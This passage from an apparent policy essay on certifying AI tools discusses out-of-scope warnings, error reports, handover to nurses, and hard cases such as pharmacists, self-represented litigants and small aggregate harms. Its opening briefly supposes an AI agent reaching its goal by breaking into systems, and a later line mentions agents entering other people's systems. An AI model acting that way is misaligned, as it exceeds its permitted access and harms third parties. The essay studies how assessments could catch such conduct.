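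The assessments would need to examine how agents reach their goals. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, makes this point in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). A test that scored only whether the agent found the spending figures could count a break-in as a success.

### What interfaces still do

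The interface still has to signal when a user goes beyond the certified use. An eye tool could reject a photograph from a camera that was not included in its testing. If a chest-pain app was not tested on pregnant women, it could stop when a user says she is pregnant.

The signal should state the particular limit. Blanchard and colleagues found that descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising than general warnings. They improved error detection in one study across three domains, though the evidence is limited. If a mistake could be severe, the app should refuse to answer rather than rely on the user to heed a warning.

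Certifiers would have to test the signal too. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions fall outside the tested use, and the app stops 40 of them, along with 19 permitted questions. Ten users still get untested advice without knowing it, so certifiers should count those ten cases as failures of the product.

Interfaces can also collect error reports. A user may learn something that no laboratory test of the app could show, such as a diagnosis she receives three weeks after the app told her not to worry. With her permission, a report button could save the conversation and the software version so investigators could try to reproduce the answer. Developers can't work out the failure rate from these reports alone. If a million conversations contain 100 dangerous answers and users report 5% of them, the developer receives five reports. Five similar reports could still justify a search of the logs if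 someone reads the reports promptly.

Finally, the interface can hand the user over to a person. If an app only tells her at three in the morning to consult a professional, she still has to find one. Connecting her to a nurse who can read the conversation and has time to deal with it removes that burden. The developer should set some triggers for the handover in advance, because a user who is convinced that she has pulled a muscle may never ask for a nurse.

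### Hard cases

A pharmacist who asks an uncertified chatbot about interactions among her own medicines would recognise many wrong answers and would bear the harm herself, but an omission could cause severe harm and be hard even for her to spot. The criteria conflict here. Stopping her would be paternalistic, so the choice should be hers as long as the developer makes clear that nobody has certified the tool for this use. Her customers didn't choose the tool and can't judge it, so her pharmacy should require evidence that it works before she uses it for them.

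Deciding who counts as capable is harder. O'Brien and colleagues' findings suggest that a user's confidence in her own checking is weak evidence that she checks well. A developer could limit access to licensed professionals, but a pharmacy licence doesn't show that someone can judge a chatbot. The limit would also exclude a patient who has managed a rare disease for 20 years and knows it better than most doctors. If a tool can harm only its user, telling her clearly what nobody has tested may protect her better than testing her expertise. An agent that can enter other people's systems needs enforced limits however skilled its user is, because the people it could harm have no say in who uses it.

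People who represent themselves in court may be unable to check AI output and have no professional to do it for them. Williams notes that AI can make an otherwise incoherent filing readable but can also add false or overstated authority. The court could allow these tools but run a citation checker on every filing and have staff review the warnings. Based on the benchmark results, this would catch most invented cases but would not reliably find misdescribed rulings. The judge or the other side would still have to find any relevant authorities the filing left out.

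Small harms can also add up. Suppose a translation tool makes polite requests slightly too blunt, most bilingual users overlook the fault, and it costs each of a million users $2. Each user could easily bear the loss and wouldn't spend much time looking for the fault. Together they lose $2 million, which may be far more than the developer would need to spend to find and fix it. The criteria should therefore treat a harm as small only if its total across everyone affected by the same fault is small. A developer or regulator can estimate that total, but a single user can't.
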